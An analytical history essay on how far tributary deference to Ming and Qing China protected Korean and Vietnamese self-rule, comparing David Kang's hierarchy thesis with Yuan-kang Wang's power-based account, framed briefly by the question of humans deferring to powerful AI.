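# Tributary submission to imperial China: how far formal deference protected Korean and Vietnamese self-rule, and whether it could protect humans under AI powers

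## What tributary submission required and what it gave in return

In a tributary relationship with imperial China, a foreign ruler formally acknowledged the emperor as his superior, sent him regular missions with gifts, and received recognition in return. The rulers of Korea and Vietnam kept up such relationships, with breaks, for most of the second millennium. For most of that time they also kept self-rule, meaning actual control over their own laws, taxes, appointments, succession and armies. Scholars disagree about how far the tributary relationships explain this self-rule. Their disagreement also bears on a newer worry, that AI systems could become too strong for humans to coerce. Formal deference (acknowledging another's superior rank in titles, documents and ceremony) might then be among the few things humans still had to offer.

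Most of the evidence comes from two Chinese dynasties, the Ming (1368–1644) and the Qing (1644–1912), the latter founded by Manchus from beyond the north-eastern frontier. In Korea, the Goryeo dynasty (918–1392) overlapped with the first decades of the Ming, and the Joseon dynasty (1392–1897) followed. Vietnam's ruling dynasty changed more often. The Trần (1225–1400) gave way to the Hồ, whom a Ming army overthrew in 1407. After a Ming occupation of about twenty years, the Lê took the throne in 1428. A rival family, the Mạc, seized it in 1527 and held the capital until 1592, when the Lê retook it. The Tây Sơn, who had begun as rebels, drove out the last Lê king in 1789, and the Nguyễn defeated them in 1802. For most of this period the Chinese court called the country Annam, while its own rulers called it Đại Việt.

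Vietnamese tribute was older than any of these houses. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, trace it to a warlord of the Red River plain who sent emissaries to the Chinese court in 973 and 975, soon after the country broke away from China. He quickly received a title. The political scientist David Kang, the paper's lead author, argues that accepting this unequal relationship kept the peace.

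### From accession to audience

The most detailed rules survive in the Collected Statutes of the Qing, an administrative manual that the dynasty issued in five editions between 1690 and 1899. Fairbank and Têng (1941) translated the main passages in *On The Ch'ing Tributary System* and warned that the statutes give little detail of what actually happened. The procedure below is therefore the official one, and I add what happened in practice where other historians describe it.

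A new ruler first took his throne and then asked for investiture, the emperor's formal grant of the title of king, with a seal and a patent (a document of appointment). Most countries' envoys carried the patent home from Beijing. Only Korea, Vietnam and Liuqiu (the Ryukyu kingdom, today's Okinawa) received a Chinese embassy to confer it. The 1764 edition reserved the Korean journey for officials of the third rank or higher. The court sent men of the fifth rank or below to Vietnam and Liuqiu, dressed in first-rank robes to raise their standing, and they had to give the robes back when they returned. Under the Ming, the envoy to Seoul read out the edict and gave the new king a hat, robes, gold, silver and silk (Nguyễn 2026, *Envoy Exchanges between Joseon Korea and Ming China*).

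Rulers with a weak claim to the throne sought Chinese recognition most urgently. Yi Seong-gye, the general who overthrew Goryeo in 1392, sent a mission within months and asked the Ming founder to choose the new dynasty's name from two candidates. The emperor chose "Joseon" but never gave Yi the full title of king. Yi's son Taejong received the patent and a gold seal in 1403. In Vietnam, the Qing invested a Lê king in 1666, after he surrendered the seal the Ming had given his family. They invested the Tây Sơn leader in 1789, the year the Lê lost the throne, and after 1802 they invested the Nguyễn ruler who had defeated the Tây Sơn. The Nguyễn ruler sent tribute, the old seal and captured pirates. The Qing emperor approved of his "respectful submissiveness" and renamed the country Yüeh-nan, the Chinese reading of "Việt Nam".

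Investiture required a ruler to follow set rules when he wrote to the Chinese court. He had to call himself "king", a rank below emperor, even if he used a higher title at home, as Vietnamese rulers did when they called themselves "emperor". He had to date every letter by the Chinese emperor's reign. He also could not write to the emperor directly, so he sent his letters to the Board of Rites, the ministry in charge of ceremony, or to a provincial governor, who reported them to the throne.

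Tributaries also had to send regular missions. Under the Qing statutes, Korea was to send one every year, Liuqiu every second year, Siam every third, and Laos and Burma (in the later editions) every tenth. Vietnam at first owed tribute every three years. By 1818 it owed tribute every two years, with one embassy delivering two instalments every four. Each country had a fixed route. The Koreans crossed the Yalu river and travelled through Mukden, and the Vietnamese entered through the southern province of Guangxi. A Vietnamese party could number a hundred, of whom twenty went on to the capital while the rest waited at the frontier at Chinese expense. Korean embassies had places for 58 named attendants and guards, plus servants, whose number was not fixed. China supplied food, horses and boats along the way. If an envoy died on the road, officials composed a funeral essay, made offerings and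 put up a stone.

In Beijing, officials inspected the goods, which had to be products of the sender's own country, then sent horses to the palace stud and daggers and deerskins to the armory. At the audience, the envoys stood in the last place on the west side of the palace courtyard. On the usher's command they performed the full kowtow, kneeling three times and touching their heads to the ground nine times. The emperor then allowed them to sit and gave them tea. European diplomats later found the kowtow intolerable, but Fairbank and Têng point out that the highest dignitaries of China performed it too, and that the emperor himself made the same kind of obeisance to Heaven. The kowtow did express inferior rank when only one side performed it, but within an order that included everyone.

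After the audience the emperor distributed gifts, and a market opened at the envoys' lodging for three or five days, with no time limit for Korea and Liuqiu. Goods that came and went with a mission were exempt from customs duty. The court banned the sale of weapons, saltpetre, copper, iron and works of history.

The Ming also restricted the envoys they welcomed. *Was Joseon a Model or an Exception?* (Cha, 2011) describes how officials confined Korean envoys to their hostel and to set routes, and let them stay at most forty days. One envoy, Heo Bong, had permission to visit the Temple of Heaven and arranged to meet a Chinese friend there, but a minor hostel official followed him and the two had only a hurried exchange. The Qing dropped the forty-day limit, and by the eighteenth century Korean scholars were walking around Beijing and attending parties with Chinese colleagues.

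### How often the missions went

The surviving counts put Korea and Vietnam on very different scales.

| Missions | Period | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam to the Ming | 1368–1644 | 74 | one every 3.7 years |
| Vietnam to the Qing | 1644–1839 | 42 | one every 4.6 years |
| Joseon to the Ming | 1392–1621 | 1,072 | 4.7 a year |
| Ming to Joseon | 1393–1626 | 186 | 0.8 a year |

The Vietnamese figures come from Kang and colleagues and the Korean ones from Nguyễn. For the Qing period, *Korean tribute missions to China*, an entry in Samurai Archives' online reference work, reports that Korea sent about three missions a year after 1645. One went at the winter solstice and carried the annual tribute, and there were on average two extra missions.

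Part of the gap between the two countries comes from what is counted. The Joseon total includes embassies for New Year, the winter solstice and the birthdays of the emperor and crown prince, as well as missions of thanks, condolence and consultation. Nguyễn classes only 155 of these missions as tribute missions proper, or roughly two every three years, which is still more than twice the Vietnamese rate. Distance explains some of the rest, since a Vietnamese embassy spent months on the road and then typically six months in Beijing.

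Averages also obscure how much politics affected the number of missions. Vietnam sent a single mission during the reign of the Yongle emperor (1403–1424), because his army occupied the country for most of it. Joseon sent him 227, about ten a year. Even under the first Ming emperor, when missions were frequent, Vietnam sent 13 in about thirty years, which does not fit Cha's remark that Vietnam and other states came almost every year despite being told to come once every three years.

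### Who came out ahead on the gifts

The common view that the emperor lost money on tribute seems right for the Ming. Cha writes that Ming emperors showed their virtue by giving back presents worth several times what they had received, and the expense explains why they tried to limit the number of tribute missions. Goryeo sent three missions in 1369 and five in 1372, and the Ming founder complained that the number had become excessive. A century later the scholar Qiu Jun urged his government to limit foreigners who came for goods they could resell at a profit.

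The same generalization is often extended to the Qing. Fairbank and Têng quote the historian T. F. Tsiang, who wrote in 1936 that the imperial gifts "were usually more valuable than the tribute". That looks wrong for Korea, the most faithful tributary. By one estimate on Samurai Archives, Korean missions in 1808 handed over goods worth more than 100,000 taels of copper (the tael was a Chinese unit of weight and money) and took home gifts worth about 30,000. The Korean court also gave Chinese embassies to Seoul roughly four times as much as its own envoys received in Beijing. These valuations are rough and come from a secondary reference work, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal. The Mongol Yuan dynasty, which ruled China before the Ming, had also given Goryeo far less than it took.

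Even the Ming balance looks worse for Korea once the Chinese envoys' demands are counted. Nguyễn lists requests for horses, falcons, cooks and virgins. In the early fifteenth century the envoys were often palace eunuchs, whose greed and violence damaged relations. From 1468 the Ming sent only civil officials to invest Korean kings.

### What each side wanted from it

The trade around the gifts was often profitable, even when the gifts themselves were not. By Nguyễn's figures, Korea supplied 67,128 horses and 11,000 cattle in eleven official exchanges over the Ming period, in return for 60,372 pieces of silk, 274,356 pieces of cloth and some medicine. The missions also carried merchandise, and fourteen embassies in 1494–1496 took 43,000 lengths of Korean cotton. Envoys brought home things that were hard to get elsewhere, such as dynastic histories, acupuncture technique and, after Korean craftsmen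 travelled with a mission in 1475, methods of making paper. Some bought bows and gunpowder, which Chinese law forbade them to have.

Recognition probably mattered more to the ruler himself than any of this did. Yi Seong-gye had taken the throne in a coup and faced quarrelling factions at home, and the emperor's recognition made his rivals easier to deal with. Kang and colleagues likewise treat investiture as key to a Vietnamese king's legitimacy among his own subjects.

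China sometimes gave its tributaries military help, but did not guarantee it. When the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea in 1592, the Ming sent an army, and after nearly seven years of war the allies drove the Japanese out. In Vietnam, Kang and colleagues count only three Chinese interventions, each after an invested king had asked for help against rebels. But the army that the Yongle emperor sent there in 1406 stayed on as an occupier.

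The emperor gained status and, if things went well, quiet borders. Chinese political thought made him the Son of Heaven, with a mandate to rule all mankind, and a procession of foreign envoys was visible proof of this. Tsiang described a more defensive motive, arguing that Chinese statesmen thought foreign relations dangerous in themselves, allowed them only in a form that acknowledged the emperor's supremacy, and granted trade to keep foreigners submissive. Tributaries could also give practical help, as in 1419, when a Korean envoy's warning allowed Ming troops to ambush a pirate fleet off Liaodong, the region next to Korea, and destroy more than 2,000 men.

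Fairbank and Têng thought it too simple to say that China bought submission with trade, partly because this explanation contradicts the Chinese court's own ideas about what it was doing.

### Sadae, and why Korea and Vietnam ranked high

Koreans called their side of the relationship sadae, "serving the great". The phrase comes from the Chinese classics, which also oblige the great state to nourish the small one. Joseon officials treated sadae as a principle of foreign policy, alongside neighbourly relations between equals, which they applied to Japan. In practice sadae meant sending regular missions, accepting investiture and using the Chinese calendar. It could rest on conviction or calculation. Many Joseon scholars revered the Ming as the centre of civilization and despised the Manchus as barbarians, yet after Manchu armies forced King Injo to submit in 1637, the court performed much the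 same ceremonies for the Qing.

Rank among tributaries depended heavily on performing these ceremonies correctly. A government needed officials who could write classical Chinese and knew the Confucian rites, and few governments outside Korea, Vietnam and Liuqiu had them. Ming records contain complaints about envoys who left their seats at banquets or clapped their hands and shook their legs. Joseon's envoys knew how to behave, and the Ming rewarded them with a privilege that no other country had, one copy of the royal calendar and a hundred of the ordinary one every year. Calendars were so scarce in Beijing at the time that students at the national university demonstrated over how they were distributed.

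Vietnam's high rank among Ming tributaries is harder to explain by proper conduct. The official history of the Ming lists it directly after Joseon, and it had a Confucian bureaucracy. But its record also included the murder of kings whom the emperor had invested, raids across the border and a successful war against Ming occupation. Cha concludes that the Ming counted Vietnam as exemplary because they wanted to leave things as they were. In 1482 an emperor even punished one of his officials for pointing out false statements in Vietnamese reports.

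Cha argues more broadly that Joseon, often treated as the textbook tributary, was the exception, and that nearly all the others routinely broke the rules. Korea therefore cannot represent tributaries in general. Joseon also followed the rules for reasons besides reverence, since it shared a border with China and had good reason to avoid giving offence. In Joseon's first years, the Ming seized on wrongly chosen characters in Korean letters, demanded that the writers be punished, and detained envoys. Cha thinks the Ming did this to deter Joseon from marching into Liaodong.

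The general regulations that Fairbank and Têng translated deal with dates, ranks, roads, retinues and goods. They don't cover a king's taxes, law courts or army, and their only requirement about succession is that he ask for a title he was usually already using. The ceremony may have protected Korean and Vietnamese self-rule by giving the Chinese court all the deference it asked for, so that it saw no reason to take more. Or self-rule may have depended instead on other things, such as how hard the two countries were to conquer and hold.

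## The view that accepted hierarchy kept the peace

David Kang believes that formal deference protected Korean and Vietnamese self-rule because it settled who ranked above whom, which removed one of the main things states fight about. He made this argument in a 2010 book, *East Asia Before the West*, and returned to it in a 2020 article in the journal *International Organization* and a 2024 book with the political scientist Xinru Ma.

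In *East Asian International Relations*, a short summary of the 2010 book, Kang starts from two patterns he sees in the region between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. First, China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan had fairly clear borders and rarely went to war with one another. China and Vietnam first marked their border in the late eleventh century, and their 1999 treaty kept essentially the same line. Second, China fought persistently with semi-nomadic peoples on its northern and western frontier. Both patterns were quite different from those in Europe, where states treated each other as formal equals and fought constantly.

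Kang attributes the peaceful pattern to hierarchy, a relationship in which both sides accept that one ranks above the other and has some authority over it. This takes more than a difference in strength, since China would have been far stronger than Vietnam even if no Vietnamese king had ever asked for investiture. The weaker courts also had to acknowledge China's rank, and in return China left them largely free to run their own affairs.

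### From agreed rank to peace

On this view, two rulers who both claim the highest rank have to keep proving it, and neither can easily ignore an insult. A Korean king who calls himself the emperor's inferior has no such claim to defend, and the emperor does not need a victory to prove his superiority. Ma and Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions*, attribute East Asia's long stability to a shared understanding of countries' relative status, and stress that this stability lasted despite massive differences in power.

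Agreement about rank also changes what each side can gain from force. Every mission from Vietnam confirmed the emperor's authority, so an obedient tributary was already giving him something he valued. Invading would risk losing that recognition for land he would have to garrison. To explain why the weaker state accepts its rank, Kang and colleagues draw on the political scientist David Lake, who treats authority as a bargain in which the ruler provides enough order to make up for the freedom the ruled give up. A king who trusts this bargain can spend less on defending his border with China and has little reason to join an alliance against China. He may also face fewer revolts, because potential rebels expect China to defend him.

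This works only if each side can read the other's signals. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, Kang said the four countries had a "common conjecture", meaning a shared vocabulary and understanding of what mattered. Educated people in all four could read Chinese characters, and the smaller states borrowed Chinese institutions such as the six ministries and the civil service examinations. When a Vietnamese letter carried the emperor's reign date, officials in Beijing knew what its author was conceding. The steppe peoples had no such institutions and mostly did not want them, which Kang thinks explains why China never reached a similar understanding with them.

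His best example is the end of the Japanese invasions of Korea in 1598. By his account, the Korean government would not have survived without the Ming army, and Chinese troops completely controlled the peninsula once the Japanese had left. The Koreans wanted the troops to stay in case the Japanese came back, but the troops went home within about a year. The difficulty of invading Korea does not easily explain their withdrawal, since the army was already there and the king depended on it, although the Ming would still have had to hold the country afterwards.

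Kang has also been reading Ming and Qing court records for what officials in Beijing said about Vietnam. He told ChinaTalk that the Qing records contain almost no discussion of invading or annexing it. When rival Vietnamese factions appealed for recognition, officials argued over which one to choose and how to avoid disruption.

### What a dominant state should have done

Kang's main opponents are realists, who explain international politics by how power is distributed among states. Realists expect trouble when one state becomes a hegemon, far stronger than the others in its region and treated as their leader. John Mearsheimer writes that in a contest between two unequal powers "the stronger state is likely to conquer its weaker rival". Kenneth Waltz expects the weaker states to resist before they are conquered, by arming and forming alliances, which realists call balancing. Both predictions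 imply that such an unequal relationship should end soon, but the tributary relationship between China and Vietnam lasted eight centuries by Kang and colleagues' reckoning.

Kang and colleagues define hierarchy as a political contract with three parts. First, the two sides agree on how to divide whatever they might fight over, including power itself. Second, they set up a way to handle later disputes. Third, the subordinate delegates some political authority to the superior, which separates a hierarchy from an ordinary international organization.

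The delegation clause fits the tributary relationship least well. The only authority that Vietnam's rulers clearly handed over was investiture, the right to confirm a new king, usually after he had taken the throne. Whether the relationship counts as a hierarchy under this definition therefore depends on how important one considers investiture, and Kang and colleagues consider it very important.

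From the definition they derive seven hypotheses, three of which describe what should happen where no hierarchy exists. Rearranged as pairs, they look like this:

| What to look for | With an accepted hierarchy | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Both sides acknowledge it openly | No prediction |
| Duration | Long | Short |
| The stronger state | Rarely attempts conquest | Tries to conquer (Mearsheimer) |
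| The weaker state's defences | Few preparations against the stronger state | Prepares for attack and watches the balance of strength (Waltz) |
| The weaker state's alliances | None against the stronger state | Allies with other weak states (Stephen Walt) |
| Intervention by the stronger state | Welcome, and in support of the ruler | No prediction |
| Institutions | The weaker state's come to resemble the stronger's | No prediction |

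Kang and colleagues find that Vietnam matches the middle column. Its court acknowledged China's rank in its diplomacy, modelled its government on China's, and did not ally with Champa, the kingdom to its south, against China. Interstate war of any kind occurred in fewer than one in ten of the years they studied.

They overstate how fully China's lesser neighbours acknowledged its higher rank, writing that these states neither believed themselves equal to China nor called themselves equal. The Vietnamese rulers who signed themselves "king" in letters to Beijing called themselves emperor at home, though Chinese doctrine allowed only one emperor. Their letters therefore don't show that they believed they ranked below him.

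The inference from peace to hierarchy has a bigger problem. Kang and colleagues reason that a dominant state would attack if there were no hierarchy, and China mostly did not attack, so there must have been a hierarchy. The argument is valid, but its first premise is the realist prediction they set out to challenge. If a dominant state sometimes leaves a neighbour alone because conquest isn't worth the effort, that prediction is false, and centuries of peace are not evidence of hierarchy.

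They also acknowledge that they do not test whether hierarchy brings peace, because that would require a period in which China and Vietnam had no hierarchic relationship, and they see none in their data. (The Ming occupation, the most obvious candidate, was itself a war.) Yet a few pages later they attribute the stability largely to the pacifying nature of the tributary order. Their evidence shows that hierarchy and long stretches of peace went together, but it cannot show that one produced the other.

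### The promise that nobody could enforce

Kang's argument depends on China practising restraint, which means choosing not to conquer, annex or exploit a weaker state when it could try. It also depends on the weaker state expecting that restraint to last. This raises the commitment problem, which is that a much stronger party struggles to make a promise believable when no one can punish it for breaking the promise later. Suppose the emperor promises to leave Vietnam alone as long as it keeps sending missions. If he or his son changes his mind in ten years, Vietnam has no court to appeal to and no army that can march on Beijing. A prudent Vietnamese king would foresee this and start building forts.

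Kang and colleagues note that most work on bargaining and war concludes that a predominant power will find it extremely hard to make such a promise credible, and they link how long a hierarchy lasts to its ability to solve this problem. But they explore what a hierarchy would look like if two sides managed to create one, and say they do not aim to explain when and why a dominant power restrains itself. Yet they write that the tributary order contained credible commitments by China not to exploit states that accepted its authority, without explaining what made those commitments credible.

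They do cite other scholars who have tried to answer the question for the modern United States. John Ikenberry argues that a leading state can tie itself to agreed rules and institutions. Martha Finnemore points out that a sole great power faces only weak material constraints, so much depends on its identity and on the society of states around it. Walt thinks other states watch how the leading power behaves and judge whether its intentions are fairly benign.

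Ikenberry's answer does not fit imperial China easily, because the emperor set the rules of tribute and they bound mainly the tributary. Finnemore's answer is closer to Kang's. A court educated in the Confucian classics would presumably think it wrong to attack an obedient king, and neighbouring rulers, who had read the same books, could count on that. But their safety then depended on each emperor's convictions, and the Yongle emperor annexed Vietnam even though his officials had studied those classics.

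### Agreement, or just power

In a ChinaTalk interview with Kang, Jordan Schneider argued that the neighbours could reach an understanding with China only because China's enormous advantage never went away. Kang agreed. He said Asia has always been a system with one massive power, and the countries around it were "stuck" and had to work out how to behave in an unequal relationship.

This is a large concession, because if the gap in power produced the agreement on rank, the agreement itself may have added little to the peace. Kang can still answer that a gap in power can lead to conquest, armed hostility or tribute, among other outcomes, and that shared ideas decided which one occurred. One could test this by comparing Korea and Vietnam with other places that faced China's power. Schneider named several, including Tibet, Xinjiang and Yunnan, all of which ended up inside China.

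Kang leans towards a cultural explanation for the steppe, since the nomads and the Chinese wanted incompatible things. His co-host, Ilari Mäkelä, replied that grassland can feed people only through herds that keep moving, so the culture may be a product of the terrain. Yunnan is harder for Kang to explain, because it was never steppe. He compared China's expansion there to that of the United States, another populous, well-organized country that moved into less organized land. The comparison is plausible, but it shifts the explanation from Confucian understanding to the strength of the neighbour's government. A working bureaucracy on the Chinese model made a kingdom easier for Beijing to deal with, but it also made the kingdom better at raising taxes and soldiers, and therefore harder to conquer. Korea and Vietnam had both advantages, so we can't tell from their survival which one mattered.

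*Beyond Power Transitions* extends the argument to challenge the theory that war becomes likely when a rising state catches up with a declining leader. Kang told ChinaTalk that East Asian dynasties nearly always fell to rebellion and decay at home. Mäkelä objected that hardly any state in the region had ever been able to overtake China, and that Japan did challenge China once it had industrialized and could do so. Kang denied that Japan ever really overtook China and attributed its expansion to the need to survive among Western empires. Whoever is right about Japan, centuries without a serious challenger are weak evidence of how the old order would have handled one.

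### Did a tribute system exist?

Some historians reject the argument because they doubt that a "tribute system" existed at all. The term owes most to John King Fairbank, the American historian who translated the Qing statutes with Têng. His 1968 edited volume, *The Chinese World Order*, offered the tribute system as a preliminary framework for understanding China's foreign relations as a whole. Textbooks then presented it as established fact.

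But Fairbank relied heavily on the records of the Chinese court, which listed almost any foreign visitor as a tributary. In 1793 Lord Macartney came to Beijing as the envoy of George III to seek better terms of trade. The court recorded him as a tribute envoy, although Britain did not consider itself subordinate to anyone. In *An Imperial Edict by Emperor Qianlong to King George III of England*, Qianlong accepted the king's gifts as offerings sent "from a long distance with sincere good wishes", and explained that the kings of all nations brought precious things to his court. Someone who read only the Chinese side of the correspondence would wrongly conclude that George III had accepted the rank of a vassal.

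Smith (2013), in *Mapping China and the Question of a China-Centered Tributary System*, writes that scholars including John Wills, James Hevia and Laura Hostetler think it makes no sense to speak of a tributary system, largely because Fairbank and his followers overemphasized it. Smith thinks this reaction has gone too far, because it has led people to ignore Fairbank's painstaking work on how tribute operated. *Mainland Chinese Historiography in Search of New National and Global Narratives* describes other critics who see China's foreign relations as a mixture of tribute, trade, power politics and war, in which tribute was not the defining element.

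Some of the criticism is political. The historian Peter Perdue denies that the tribute system existed and regards the recent interest in it as a way of spreading the Chinese leadership's story of a "peaceful rise". Millward (2023), in *Sinicisation, the Tribute System and Dynasties*, counts it among three popular ideas that help Beijing justify territorial expansion and the assimilation of minorities. This doesn't refute Kang, since a politically convenient idea can still be right, but it does draw attention to Inner Asia, which his account says little about. The Qing roughly doubled the territory of the Ming, mostly by conquest there. They also had a long struggle with the Zunghars, a Mongol state, in which both sides competed for influence in Tibet. That struggle looks a lot like the balance-of-power politics that Kang considers European.

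Kang's reply, pieced together from his essay and the interview, is that he claims less than his critics suppose. He says there was plenty of violence in the region and places most of it on the frontier. By "tribute system" he mainly means investiture and the sending of missions. He thinks the parties were always adjusting the rules and arguing over them, rather than all obeying a code drawn up in the sixth century. His work with colleagues on Vietnam also draws on a chronicle that the Vietnamese court commissioned in the nineteenth century, so it does not rest on Chinese records alone.

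This seems to me a good answer to the Macartney problem. Vietnamese and Korean kings, unlike George III, did ask for investiture, and their own records confirm it. But if the theory covers only settled states with Confucian governments, it covers just four countries, and one of them, Japan, was a tributary for only part of the period. With so few cases, which Kang selected partly because they got on well, it is hard to show that the institutions caused the good relations.

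### The tribute order in 2026

The idea has recently resurfaced outside universities. In May 2026 Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, gave a television interview after a month of travelling in Asia. He said that foreign leaders were going to Beijing to "recognize the differences in power", as they had under the old tribute system (Westin and Dufner, 2026, *Ray Dalio says China’s ascent ushers in era of ‘tribute system’*).

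The following month, Dalio wrote in his essay *The Tribute System* that Asia was in "the very early stage of a shift to a tribute-system-type order", which might spread further. His reasons were that America's handling of Iran's seizure of the Strait of Hormuz had convinced Asian leaders that the United States would not fight for them, and that China's export earnings had given it great buying power. He expects China to reward friendly countries and pressure the rest, mostly without violence, and to move towards control of Taiwan in the same way. He adds that he is wrong about a third of the time in the markets and may be wrong here.

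In Dalio's tribute order, weaker states bow to power and money, while Kang's theory depends on a shared culture that made China's superior rank seem right. Kang wrote in 2012 that the tribute system was "gone, never to return", and that few people in East Asia still looked to China as the cultural centre of the world.

The commentator Arnaud Bertrand criticized Dalio on different grounds. In *Is Ray Dalio correct that China is reviving the tribute system?*, he argues that China held the old order together through generosity, giving gifts and trading rights worth far more than the tribute, and that its main punishment was to withhold them. These privileges were so valuable that merchants posed as envoys, and in 1438 three members of a delegation from Java turned out to come from the Chinese province of Fujian. This supports Bertrand's account of the Ming, but it also means that a mission did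 not always show that anyone accepted China's rank. His account is too favorable to China as a general description, since Korea paid out more than it received under the Qing and had first submitted to them under military force.

*Fundamentally flawed* (2026), an August article in China's official People's Daily, rejects talk of a "modern tributary system" as a new version of the old "China threat" story. It says that more than twenty heads of state had visited China since late 2025 as representatives of sovereign equals. The article blames Fairbank for the confusion, because the English word "tribute" comes from the taxes Rome imposed on conquered provinces, while the Chinese term referred to court visits and ceremonial gifts. Its view of the imperial past is much closer to Kang's. It acknowledges that the old order was hierarchical but calls it ritualistic and oriented towards peace.

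Kang and colleagues' first hypothesis, that both sides in a stable hierarchy openly recognize their relative rank, can be used to test the claim of a revival. The Joseon kings acknowledged their lower rank in writing several times a year. Today the visiting presidents acknowledge no superior, and the newspaper of China's ruling party denies that there is one. Their visits are therefore not formal deference, though they may well reflect China's growing power.

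## The view that military power decided who deferred to whom

Kang credits the long peace to agreement about rank. The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang thinks military power produced that agreement. In his 2011 book *Harmony and War* and a later article on medieval East Asia, he argues that weaker rulers deferred to stronger ones, and that the terms changed with the balance of strength. Kang's *International Relations Theory and East Asian History* (2013) introduces the article and responds to it, quoting Wang's description of tribute as the "raw reality of power masked by the benign Confucian rhetoric".

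Wang argued against the view he had learned growing up in Taiwan, that a peaceful Confucian culture made China defensive-minded. He studied under Mearsheimer, and in *Harmony and War* he claims that China behaved like any other great power, taking the offensive when it was relatively strong and the defensive when it was relatively weak. The historian Paul Jakov Smith, in a review of the book, found this combination of history and theory "discordant".

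The dispute is hard to settle using the Ming and Qing periods, because China was then both the strongest state in the region and the source of its most admired culture, and either fact could explain why Korea and Vietnam deferred. Wang therefore turns to the Song dynasty (960–1279), when China was no longer dominant. Song officials were as Confucian as those of the Ming, and the philosopher Zhu Xi, whose reading of the classics later became orthodox in China, Korea and Vietnam, lived under the dynasty. The Song court should have insisted on the emperor's supremacy regardless of military defeats if belief in that supremacy determined rank, but given way to stronger neighbours if power did.

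### How the Song court gave way

The Khitan people had built the Liao state on the steppe and in a strip of northern China. In 1004 its army reached the Yellow River north of the Song capital, Kaifeng, and stalled there, deep in enemy territory. Under the settlement of January 1005, the two rulers recognized each other as emperors and called each other brothers, despite the doctrine of a single Son of Heaven. The Song also promised yearly payments of silver and silk, which the treaty text described as help with the Liao's military expenses.

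The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, then founded the Jin dynasty and destroyed the Liao. They took Kaifeng in 1127, carried off the emperor and his father, and drove what remained of the court south. In 1141 the new Song emperor accepted the rank of subject, and the Jin sent him a patent of investiture, just as Chinese emperors had sent them to Korean kings.

| Settlement | What came before it | Song emperor's rank | Silver a year (taels) | Silk a year (bolts) |
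|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1005, Liao | Liao invasion ends in stalemate | Equal, as a brother | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 1042, Liao | Liao threatens war while the Song is fighting elsewhere | Equal | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 1141, Jin | Jin conquers northern China | Subject | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 1165, Jin | Jin invasion fails, then a Song attack fails | Nephew to the Jin emperor | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 1208, Jin | Song attack fails | Nephew, with the Jin emperor as a more senior uncle | 300,000 | 300,000 |

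These terms fit Wang's argument well. The same Confucian court accepted equality with a neighbour it could not beat. It accepted a lower rank after the Jin defeated it, and its rank rose again after the Jin failed to conquer the south.

Goryeo's choices also fit this view. Its elite admired Song civilization, but after a Liao invasion in 993 the king adopted the Liao calendar and sent tribute to the Liao instead of the Song. Goryeo fought off later invasions, destroyed a Liao army in 1019, and then resumed sending tribute to the Liao. In 1126 it accepted the Jin as its superior. This record supports Wang over Kang, who wrongly writes that Goryeo had tributary relations with the Song but not with the Liao, and treats this as evidence that shared culture made stable relations possible.

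A settlement of 1044 fits this view less well. The Tanguts of the Xia state, in the north-west, had defeated several Song armies, yet their ruler agreed to call himself a subject in return for roughly 255,000 units of silver, silk and tea a year. The war had worn out both sides, so his weaker position may explain part of this, but he also gave up little by accepting a title that the Song court valued highly. In 1042 the Song and Liao had quarrelled over the verb for Song payments to the Liao, because the Liao wanted one that implied giving to a superior. If titles and verbs only reflected who was stronger, neither court would have had much reason to bargain over them.

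Wang also has to measure strength by something other than who deferred to whom. The Song had about 50 million people, according to the figure Kang gave ChinaTalk, far more than any of its northern neighbours, and was much richer. But its cavalry was weaker, partly because the Liao held the northern prefectures that guarded the plain. Battles are a fair test of military strength, but it is circular to infer strength from the titles and then use strength to explain them.

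### What the payments bought

Deference and payment also delayed war for the Song. The peace with the Liao lasted 117 years, until 1122. The payments were a small fraction of what the Song spent on its army, and much of the silver probably came back through trade at the border markets.

The Song, which was the paying side, broke this peace. Its leaders still wanted the northern prefectures they had lost, so they allied with the Jin to take them back. The alliance destroyed a neighbour that had kept its promises for over a century, and the Jin, who replaced it, took Kaifeng within five years. Kang told ChinaTalk that the Song was so fixated on the prefectures that it missed greater dangers, and he thinks the same mistake later helped the Mongols.

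The Song's submission to the Jin brought a less reliable peace. The two states fought again in the 1160s, in 1206–1208 and from 1217. But the Song survived for 138 years after its emperor accepted the rank of subject, and outlasted the Jin by 45 years.

Some of this time was due to the Song's military strength rather than its deference. The Song had more than a million soldiers in the 1040s, and after 1127 it had a river fleet that made the Yangzi very hard to cross. The Liao and the Jin could expect heavy losses if they broke their promises, so the commitment problem was milder than it would have been for a state that could not fight back. Even so, in 1042 the Liao threatened war while the Song was busy elsewhere, and the Song doubled its silver payments. A ruler who pays for peace may have to pay more whenever the other side sees a chance to demand it.

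### Kang's objection to the Song test

Kang accepts that Wang has disproved the idea that Confucian courts were always peaceful, but he denies that the Song case tests his own theory. He argues that hierarchy depends on what both sides believe, and that Wang mostly examines the Chinese side. He also thinks that the Liao rejected Chinese civilization, so his theory, like realism, would predict trouble between the Song and the Liao. He adds that the region in the tenth to twelfth centuries was a different system from the one he studies, which begins in the fourteenth.

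The objection about timing is reasonable, because a theory about accepted hierarchy doesn't have to explain a period when nobody had agreed on one. But leaving out such periods means that Kang's theory doesn't explain how a hierarchy arises, while Wang's does.

The objection about culture is much weaker. Kang expects the Song and Liao to have had difficulty settling their relative status, yet they settled it in 1005 and then had more than a century of peace. Conversely, the Jin rulers held examinations in the Confucian classics and had the texts translated into Jurchen, but still went to war with the Song repeatedly. The Song and Liao do fit one of Kang's hypotheses, that two states which agree on their ranks will have a stable relationship, because they agreed that they were equals. Their peace suggests that agreement about rank can help even when two states don't share a civilization and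 neither ranks first.

### Hui's case against explaining peace by culture

In *‘Getting Asia right’*, the political scientist Victoria Hui (2023) goes further and argues that "Confucianism", "China" and "hegemony" each cover too much variety to explain a long peace. She also faults Wang for assuming that Confucianism teaches peace and then showing that emperors ignored it.

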